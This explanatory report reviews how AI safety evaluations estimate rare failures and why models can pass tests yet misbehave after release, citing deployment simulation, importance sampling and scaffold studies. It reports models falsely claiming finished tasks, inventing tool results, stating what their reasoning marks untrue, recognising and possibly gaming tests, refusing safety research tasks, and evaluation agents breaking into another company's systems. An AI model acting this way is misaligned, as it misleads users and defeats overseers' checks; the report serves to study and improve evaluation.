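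4. They looked for the lowest rate at which a type has no more than a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times.

A type that occurs 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or about 0.0029%. This is nearly seven times the 0.0004% that the rule of three gives for the same sample, mostly because the audit needs more than one occurrence. At 10 million conversations a day, a new type just below the threshold could occur about 285 times a day.

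The sample came from after GPT-5.4's release, so this threshold could not have been used in deciding to release it. The same calculation for a simulation of 200,000 conversations would give a threshold of 0.01%, or 1,000 a day.

Allowing 100 new types instead of 10 raises the threshold only slightly, to about 0.0034%. The assumption that the audit detects every type that occurs at least 10 times matters much more. Ten occurrences in 700,000 conversations is one in 70,000, and the audit has to identify them as a new type without a prior description of it. If it missed one in five of the types that occur at least 10 times, the chance of missing a type at the threshold would rise from 0.5% to about 20%. If it detected only types that occur at least 100 times, the threshold would rise to about 0.018%.

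There is little evidence that the audit is this sensitive. It found no new type of misbehaviour in the GPT-5.4 conversations, but an audit that misses things would also find none. Its one known success came when Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. It detected "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. A more informative test would be to plant ten examples of a made-up misbehaviour among the 700,000 conversations and check whether the audit detects it.

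### Once in ten million conversations

Williams and colleagues also give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in every 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

More than nine simulations in ten would miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. After release, at 10 million conversations a day, that failure would happen once a day on average. The chance of at least one case is 63% on any given day and 99.9% within a week.

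The developer would need to simulate 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing this failure in a test. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling to avoid needing so many, though they have not yet tried it. The developer would divide conversations into groups, sample more from the groups where misbehaviour seems likely, and weight each group by its share of real traffic.

Suppose a model fails only when it holds someone's passwords, which happens in 1% of conversations, and that its failure rate in those conversations is one in 100,000. Simulating 1 million of them would produce about 10 failures, and multiplying the resulting rate by 1% would give the correct overall rate of one in 10 million. Targeting this group reduces the number of simulated conversations needed, but if the failures happen outside it, the simulation will find none.

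### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures that the test never showed. They use the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query may get only safe replies in a test and still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The larger the set of queries, the higher its highest elicitation probability tends to be, and the method extrapolates this rise:

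1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each one into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score there back into a probability.

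The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose upper tail is close to a straight line on these axes.

In an invented example with two points instead of ten, the tenth highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is 10⁻⁴ and the highest is 10⁻³. The size of the exponent therefore falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 2.25 and then to 1.69. The worst of 10,000 queries would then produce a bad reply about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2% of the time.

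To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 others.

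The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

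Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply in a deployment of up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but these forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries.

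The researchers also tested the method on ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the evaluation set had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

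The method assumes that queries after release come from the same source as those in the test, so attackers who adapt to the model can make the forecasts too low. The line is also fitted to ten points, so another random set of queries could give quite a different forecast. If a behaviour needs a trigger that no test query contains, the ten highest scores would probably show no sign of it. The method was tested on extrapolations of at most a factor of a thousand, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

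### Making bad replies common, then correcting for it

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure elicitation probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues then developed it. Evaluators collect replies from an altered model that misbehaves often, then correct for how much less likely the original model is to write the same replies.

Angell and colleagues first showed that testing one reply per request can miss requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

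To build the altered model, they compare the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and find the pattern linked to refusing. They partly remove that pattern, which makes harmful replies more common. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' predictions or let the original model finish each reply. They try many settings on a tenth of the requests and keep the one that should give the most stable estimates. The estimated probability of a harmful reply is then

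(1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the harmful replies *x*

where *k* is the number of replies, *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of writing reply *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the altered model's. Suppose that 200 of 500 replies are harmful and that the original model is 1/4,000 as likely to write each of them. The estimate is 200/4,000/500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing even one such failure.

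Angell and colleagues compared failure rates estimated from 1,000 replies per request with ordinary counts from 10,000. The two roughly agreed for most requests, and they report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. But they left out the requests with an ordinary count of zero, where failures are rarest. By the rule of three, zero failures in 10,000 replies shows only that the rate is probably below 0.03%. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and the comparison could not confirm estimates that low.

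They also used estimates from 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable. This was probably easier than forecasting real use, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups.

The estimate can also be too low without any warning sign. If the original model can give a harmful reply that the altered one almost never writes, the sample will probably not include it. The method requires access to the model's internals, so most outside evaluators can't use it on commercial models. It also relies on an AI judge to recognise harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

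Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a later benchmark, *PosteriorBench*, to test whether altered models produce the same kinds of bad replies as the original model. They collected a billion replies from a very small model to learn what its rare replies looked like. The behaviours were simple, such as using a profane word, with rates from one in ten to one in 100,000. No method they tried both used little compute and produced replies like the real ones. When they altered the model's internal activity, as Angell and colleagues do, how badly the method failed depended more on which behaviour was tested than on how rare it was. The benchmark did not measure errors in the estimated probabilities, but those estimates tend to be less accurate when the replies differ from the real ones.

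Evaluators who can only send prompts to a model can also estimate how often it gives extreme replies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score the severity of each reply, keep the prompts with the most severe replies, generate variations of them, and repeat. The estimated probability of an extreme reply is the product of the shares of prompts that pass each step. If one prompt in ten passes each of four steps, the estimate is one in 10,000. They used the method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long replies, and report that it can need as few as 200 evaluations.

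The method works for reply length because length increases gradually, so each step can target slightly longer replies. Many dangerous behaviours have no such scale. Xun and colleagues point out that an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't. The prompts also come from a random process, not from users, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating their probabilities as estimates of how often a behaviour will occur after release.

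## Why a model can pass its evaluations and still cause harm

A large test with correct statistics can still mislead. Evaluators measure one version of a system, using one set of prompts and one grading method, and each of these may differ from what happens after release. Some differences make a model look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous.

### Topics that nobody tested

A company that takes clean results as a sign that a model is generally safe assumes that its tests cover the ways the model could do harm. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts produced scores for nine of the 20 types of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked in real conversations. All nine were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, and they did not include the four most common types of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4.

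| Misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 after release | Cases per 100,000 replies | Scored by Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stating something as true that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 322 | No |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it had not | 259 | No |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 247 | No |
| Misreporting or inventing the results of a tool | 207 | No |
| Forbidden sexual content | 110 | Yes |
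| Harassment | 63 | Yes |

A board that saw only the Challenging Prompts results would have learned about harassment but not about false claims of finished work. An omission like this always makes a model look safer, because a test can't record failures on topics it leaves out. OpenAI runs other tests too, so the table is not a list of problems it ignored. The most common types are also not the most serious.

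A test may also fail to cover the topic it is named for. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) planned to use 500 questions to test sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He later realised that the questions tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether a model uses self-attention, a standard component. He replaced them and kept the old questions as a control. In a small comparison that included ten of the factual questions, five models answered 77% of those correctly but gave non-sycophantic answers to only 34% of the real sycophancy questions. Anyone who mistook the 77% for a sycophancy result would have thought the models more than twice as resistant to sycophancy as they were.

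### Prompts unlike real ones

Evaluators often choose prompts because they are hard. Challenging Prompts come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so failure rates on them are far higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, while about 0.06% of its replies to real users contained harassment. Someone who read the test rate as a forecast would have overestimated the real rate by a factor of about 330.

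A model that does better than its predecessor on hard prompts sometimes does worse with real users, so the scores can mislead even about the direction of change. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on sexual-content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. These scores would have wrongly reassured leaders about sexual content and worried them needlessly about violent wrongdoing. One likely reason for the mismatch is that prompts older models failed on are best at revealing those models' weaknesses.

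Defenders of hard prompts reply that evaluators run stress tests to find failures, not to estimate how often they happen. Car makers likewise crash cars into walls, even though few drivers hit one. If one prompt can get working instructions for a weapon out of a model, the developer needs to know, even if almost nobody would send it. Williams and colleagues agree that traditional evaluations are crucial for stress-testing and for catching rare, severe failures. They offer deployment simulation as an improvement only for describing what a model will do in ordinary use and how often.

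The defence is good as long as nobody reads the score as a rate. It works better for failures than for passes, because one failure proves that the model can fail, while a pass shows only that this team didn't find a failure with these prompts. How strong that evidence is depends on how hard the team looked.

### Abilities that the test did not bring out

A capability score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model can pass and then turn out to be more capable when users have better prompts, better tools or more computing power than the evaluators had.

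Even the wording of instructions can change a model's score substantially. Gringras gave six models 300 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Llama 4 Maverick answered 69.0% correctly when asked directly. When he ran it through a chain of four calls, it answered 79.3% correctly with minimal instructions and 87.7% with firm instructions to check for misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, going from 98.3% when asked directly to 98.7% with the firm instructions. An evaluator who tried only the direct question would have measured Opus about right but underestimated Llama 4 by almost 19 percentage points, and could not have told from the scores which one was too low. These questions are harmless, and the effect on dangerous abilities could be larger or smaller.

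A model's best performance also changes after the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review that over 100 experts helped guide, that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. A test that allows little computing power may therefore measure a weaker system than the one a well-funded user can run a year later.

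### Errors in grading

Software grades the replies in a large test, so the result is only as good as the software. An earlier version of Gringras's study identified refusals by searching for key phrases. When he regraded the replies with an AI judge, only one of five exploratory findings held up unchanged. For example, the phrase search had found information leaks in 39% of one set of intermediate steps, while the judge found them in 4%.

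Two other errors came from bugs. In one, a program that extracted the letter of a multiple-choice answer read the word "I" at the start of a sentence as answer I. Two commercial toolkits for building AI agents differed by 48 percentage points until Gringras fixed this bug, which reduced the gap to 15. In the other, the software left the answer options out of the prompts, so no model chose the option "unknown", and this looked like a large increase in social bias. Gringras found both bugs by reading the exact prompts and replies. His statistical check, which reran the analysis under many assumptions, had not detected the first one.

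AI judges make mistakes too. On the replies that Gringras checked with a second judge, the two agreed 94.7% of the time. A disagreement of about 5% matters little when a quarter of all replies fail, but it could make a failure rate of one in a thousand hard to measure.

These examples mostly made models look worse than they were, but grading errors can also hide real failures. Williams and colleagues point out that graders often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and that future models' reasoning may be harder to read or leave out key steps. Graders would then mark some deceptive replies as honest. Checking the forecast against real conversations might not expose the error, because OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release. If the graders always miss a certain type of lie, it would be missing from both counts, and the counts would still match.

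### A deployed system that differs from the tested one

Many safety scores come from testing a bare model, which receives a prompt and returns a reply. Customers often run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that breaks up tasks, gives the model tools or makes it check its own work. Gringras designed his main experiment to measure how much scaffolds change the scores.

He used six models as their developers offered them in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each received the same 2,617 test items on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. It answered them in four set-ups:

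- **Direct:** the model receives the question and answers it.
- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator, before answering.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines them.

That makes 62,808 answers. Gringras removed 2,696, mostly because they came from the wrong model or were empty, and analysed the other 60,112. He had publicly registered his main hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which left him less room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

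On average across the four tests, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% of answers using ReAct, 75.0% using a critic and 68.6% using map-reduce. The drop of 7.3 percentage points with map-reduce amounts to about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Part of that loss probably occurred because most of the tests were multiple-choice, and the scaffold's calls that answered the separate parts almost never received the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The cause matters less to a customer, whose software could drop an important part of a question in the same way.

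The averages also hide large changes in individual models. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4, while the average for the five models with sycophancy data changed by only 0.4 points. Testing the models directly would therefore have overstated the safety of a map-reduce product built on Claude Opus 4.6 and understated the safety of one built on Llama 4.

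A system can also change after it is deployed. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical type of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. They warn that OpenAI was also changing its system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) and other settings during that time. Even if evaluators test the exact system on launch day, their results may no longer apply a month later.

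### Question format and the case against a single score

Gringras ran a smaller experiment on question format. Five models each answered 220 questions, both with and without answer options. They answered each version twice, once directly and once through a scaffold in which three calls each received the whole question and a fourth combined their answers, for a total of 4,400 answers.

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
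|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Switching between the multiple-choice and open-ended versions therefore moved the scores by about 5 to 20 points. The models were the same throughout, so none became safer or more dangerous. The switch also changed the grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge assessed the open-ended ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the grading.

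A shift of this size could decide whether a model passes. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% with answer options and 75.0% without, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and 60.0%. With a hypothetical pass mark of 50%, Opus would fail with the options and pass without them. Removing the options also moves Opus from behind GPT-5.2 to ahead of it.

Companies may want to combine such results into one safety score, and Gringras warns against using one for release decisions. He estimated its reliability with a generalisability coefficient, *G*, which runs from 0 to 1:

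*G* = variance between models / (variance between models + variance from the choice of tests and set-ups)

A *G* near 1 would mean that models keep their relative positions when evaluators switch to other tests and set-ups. Gringras estimated *G* at 0.251. The variance between models was 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. These figures imply that the choice of tests and set-ups adds a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A model that is 3 points ahead on one selection could easily be behind on another.

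The estimate is very uncertain because only five models had complete data. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). Gringras claims only that the data can't show whether a combined score is good enough for a go/no-go decision, not that such a score is worthless. He estimates that tripling the number of tests and doubling the number of set-ups would raise *G* only to 0.51.

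A combined score can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the test of unsafe and harmless requests, a model should answer 375 of the 500 requests and refuse 125. A model that never refused anything would score 75%, slightly above the 74.5% that the six models averaged when asked directly. Map-reduce raised the average by 8.4 points, but that isn't necessarily an improvement in safety, because the share of unsafe requests that Llama 4 refused fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

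The study has limits. It didn't cover weapons, cyberattacks or scheming, and leading developers already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities. Gringras also built most of his software with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Excluding Opus's results shrinks the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but the loss remains clear.

### Evaluation awareness

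Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave differently than it would with real users, which would violate evaluators' assumption that it behaves the same way in both settings.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways, using transcripts from real conversations, simulated deployment and six groups of traditional tests. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2, the detector, read each complete transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Second, an AI monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit remarks that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend). Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model is overseen or graded.

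| Transcripts | Detector labelled as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (school mathematics contest) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |
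| OpenAI-Proof QA (OpenAI's private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.8% |
| MonorepoBench (OpenAI's private programming tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.9% |

The detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of transcripts of real conversations. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the solution in a file with a set name. Most of its mistakes on real conversations seem to have involved people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

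The result shows that these tests are easy to recognise, but not that GPT-5.2 noticed every test while taking it, because the detector had been told to look for tests and GPT-5.2 had not. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test, although the detector recognised practically every transcript as a test. The overall rate of such mentions, 26.8%, comes mostly from one large test about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 43.7%. GPT-5.2 may still have noticed tests it didn't mention, since it may not write down everything that affects its answer.

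Noticing a test also doesn't always change what a model does. Williams and colleagues had an AI monitor rate, from 0 to 4, how strongly a model's remarks about being tested had influenced its decisions. The average was 1.14 for the scheming tests and 0.05 for the tests of cheating. This is evidence of some influence, but it depends on an AI's reading of the model's reasoning. A stronger test would compare the model's behaviour on the same task with and without the cues that it is being tested.

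Other research is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. But Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that such a change is possible. No fixed correction for evaluation awareness could therefore suit every model. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Decision-makers had no answer as a result, but they also weren't given a pass that they might have trusted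 too much.

More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, and they have partly worked. *Investigating models for misalignment*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The models acted as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, where they had chances to sabotage safety research. To check its realism, the researchers ran the simulation on tasks from their own everyday use of an AI coding tool. The models could not reliably tell these simulated runs from the real ones. But when asked, they could still tell the sabotage tests from ordinary work.

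The simulated surroundings were therefore convincing, but the tasks revealed that they were tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the full account of the work, suggests that this may be unavoidable. Many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it is given one of these tasks. Deployment simulation uses real conversations, so it avoids most of these cues but mainly covers what people already ask. As a result, the most realistic tests tend to cover everyday misbehaviour, and tests for the most severe harms are the easiest to recognise.

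AISI found no sabotage by any of the three models. It calls this encouraging initial evidence but adds that its method might miss a model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused certain safety research tasks. A refusal isn't sabotage, but it provides little evidence about what the model would do if it accepted the task. AISI says an important next step is to search actively for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

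Researchers often use "evaluation gap" to mean the difference between a model's test results before release and its behaviour afterwards. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Loopholes can also make a model look more capable than it is by giving it a shortcut to a high score.

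Companies can take precautions even when testing leaves a risk uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Evaluation awareness makes this kind of caution harder, because a distorted result may look like an ordinary pass.

### Harm before release

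Even a perfect test can come too late. According to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, whose main danger is to the people who buy them. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, argues that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, in three ways:

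- Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use them to do harm.
- Employees could misuse the model in secret.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or while staff use it.

A model can cause harm during its evaluation, before there is a result that could prevent it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

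METR objects mostly to the timing of the tests. It thinks testing before release is probably necessary but not sufficient, and wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities at least before staff use a model widely. Earlier tests would help with misuse by employees and unintended behaviour in internal use, but less with harm during training. Preventing theft of the model's weights requires security, and METR notes that theft is harder to undo than the other risks. A company can end misuse by withdrawing a model from customers or staff, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

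For this reason, METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security begins long before anyone uses them. The comparison is most convincing for models that could help build weapons or automate AI research, and weaker for a model whose worst likely failure is a rude reply.

A risk estimate that covers only the period from the day of release leaves out this earlier harm. A company could include it by starting the period on the day staff first use the model or, for theft, at the point when training produces weights worth stealing.

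## How well evaluations have predicted behaviour after release

To find out how often safety evaluations mislead people, someone has to predict before a release how the model will behave and then check what it does. Alan Chan's 2024 paper *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposed scoring such predictions. In June 2026 OpenAI published what seems to be the most detailed comparison so far of forecasts with real use.

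### Chan's proposal to score predictions

Chan's "prediction evaluation" tests how well evaluators understand a model. The evaluators see the results of one set of tests and predict the results of another set, which they aren't allowed to run. A judge then scores the predictions.

Chan gives the example of a regulator that licenses high-risk models. A developer submits a model and its test results. The regulator writes further tests of the same kind of task, with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer's staff in a monitored place where they can't run the model. The staff predict whether the model will succeed at each test. If their predictions are little better than chance, the regulator might ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release.

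Staff can score well at predicting a model's behaviour without understanding the model. If the model succeeds at nine tasks in ten, someone who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time. Chan suggests comparing the staff with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing power its training used.

The direction of an error also matters, because a developer that underestimates a dangerous ability may release a model it should have held back. But a regulator that punishes only underestimates gives developers a reason to exaggerate. Chan suggests that regulators could also assess the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalise developers who consistently overestimate.

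Chan isn't sure that predicting test results is worth the effort. A developer with doubts about its tests could run more of them instead of making predictions. If nobody can predict test results well, prediction scores won't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A good score is limited evidence about real use, where a model receives a far wider range of requests. A bad score may be more informative, since a team that can't predict further test results probably can't predict real behaviour.

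### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts directly with the behaviour of released models. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model, with identifying information removed, and cuts each one off after a user's message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
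3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for the AI graders that count each kind. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast.
5. If the developer releases the model, the same graders count the same misbehaviours in real conversations.

For GPT-5.4, for example, the graders flagged hateful content in about 25 of every 100,000 simulated replies. After release they flagged it in 39 of every 100,000 real replies, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.6. The developer locks the graders in advance, so it can't change what counts as hateful content once it knows the outcome.

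The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their forecasts therefore cover ordinary chat much better than office work or programming.

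The simulation also replaces only one reply per conversation, so it would miss a problem that builds up as a user responds to the new model over many turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

### What the forecasts had to beat

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They preregistered these forecasts, filing them publicly along with the rules for scoring them. They also used old data to make forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, when the outcomes were already known.

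A forecast is useful only if it beats simpler methods. One is to assume that every misbehaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model. Another is to use the results of Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI already relies on for launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). These results are failure rates on hard prompts, so Williams and colleagues had to convert them into rates for ordinary use. For each of the nine types of misbehaviour that Challenging Prompts cover, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of the real rate, using data from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. With only three points per line, this method is imprecise and fairly easy to beat.

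They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is *p* and the graders find *K* cases in *N* real replies, the penalty is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The penalty is lowest when *p* equals the real rate. It gives the most weight to common misbehaviours, even when the forecasts for rare ones are much further off. GPT-5.4 stated things that its own reasoning marked as untrue in 322 of every 100,000 replies, about 2.5 times the forecast of 127. Its rate of calculator hacking (passing off sums as web searches) was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. By calculation from these rates, the first error adds about 105 per 100,000 replies to the penalty and the second adds about 73.

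### How accurate the forecasts were

On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and real rates across the 60 forecasts for the three models was 0.91, where 1 would mean the points fell on a perfect straight line. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7.

Both figures look less impressive next to those from assuming that rates don't change. Some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, so even last year's rates correlate well with this year's. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change assumption. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. The worst error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the no-change assumption.

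The preregistered test also found no advantage over assuming no change. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time. A few common misbehaviours largely determined the average. The simulation would have had the lower average if the test had excluded statements marked as untrue in the model's own reasoning, and a larger disadvantage if it had excluded misreported or invented tool results.

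The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), with a lower penalty for six of nine misbehaviours. Most of its advantage came from sexual content, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing (helping with crimes that involve no direct violence). GPT-5.4 failed none of the Challenging Prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, which converted to a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

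Williams and colleagues put more weight on misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, because those matter most to a release decision. The nine types of misbehaviour that both methods cover had 13 such changes across the three releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12, and Challenging Prompts seven. Across all 20 types, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

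The gap between 12 and seven is partly due to how Williams and colleagues counted ties. Three of the 13 changes were in extremist content, where the Challenging Prompts score was 0.0% every time and so predicted neither an increase nor a decrease. Williams and colleagues counted all three as wrong for Challenging Prompts. Excluding those three changes, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven.

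For large changes, the simulation also estimated GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the no-change assumption in eight of 11 cases. For smaller changes, it did so in only three of nine. The no-change assumption is bound to do badly when rates change a lot, and a board can't know before a release which rates will do so. The result across all 20 misbehaviours is therefore more relevant to a decision that has to be made in advance.

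### What changed after registration

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the real outcomes on 21 April, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to them. The measurement period was already over by then.

After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. A calculation error had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. They had also copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. Correcting both mistakes made the results less favourable to the simulation.

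| Version of the analysis | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release (6 March) | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved forecasts, outcomes still unseen (20 April) | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

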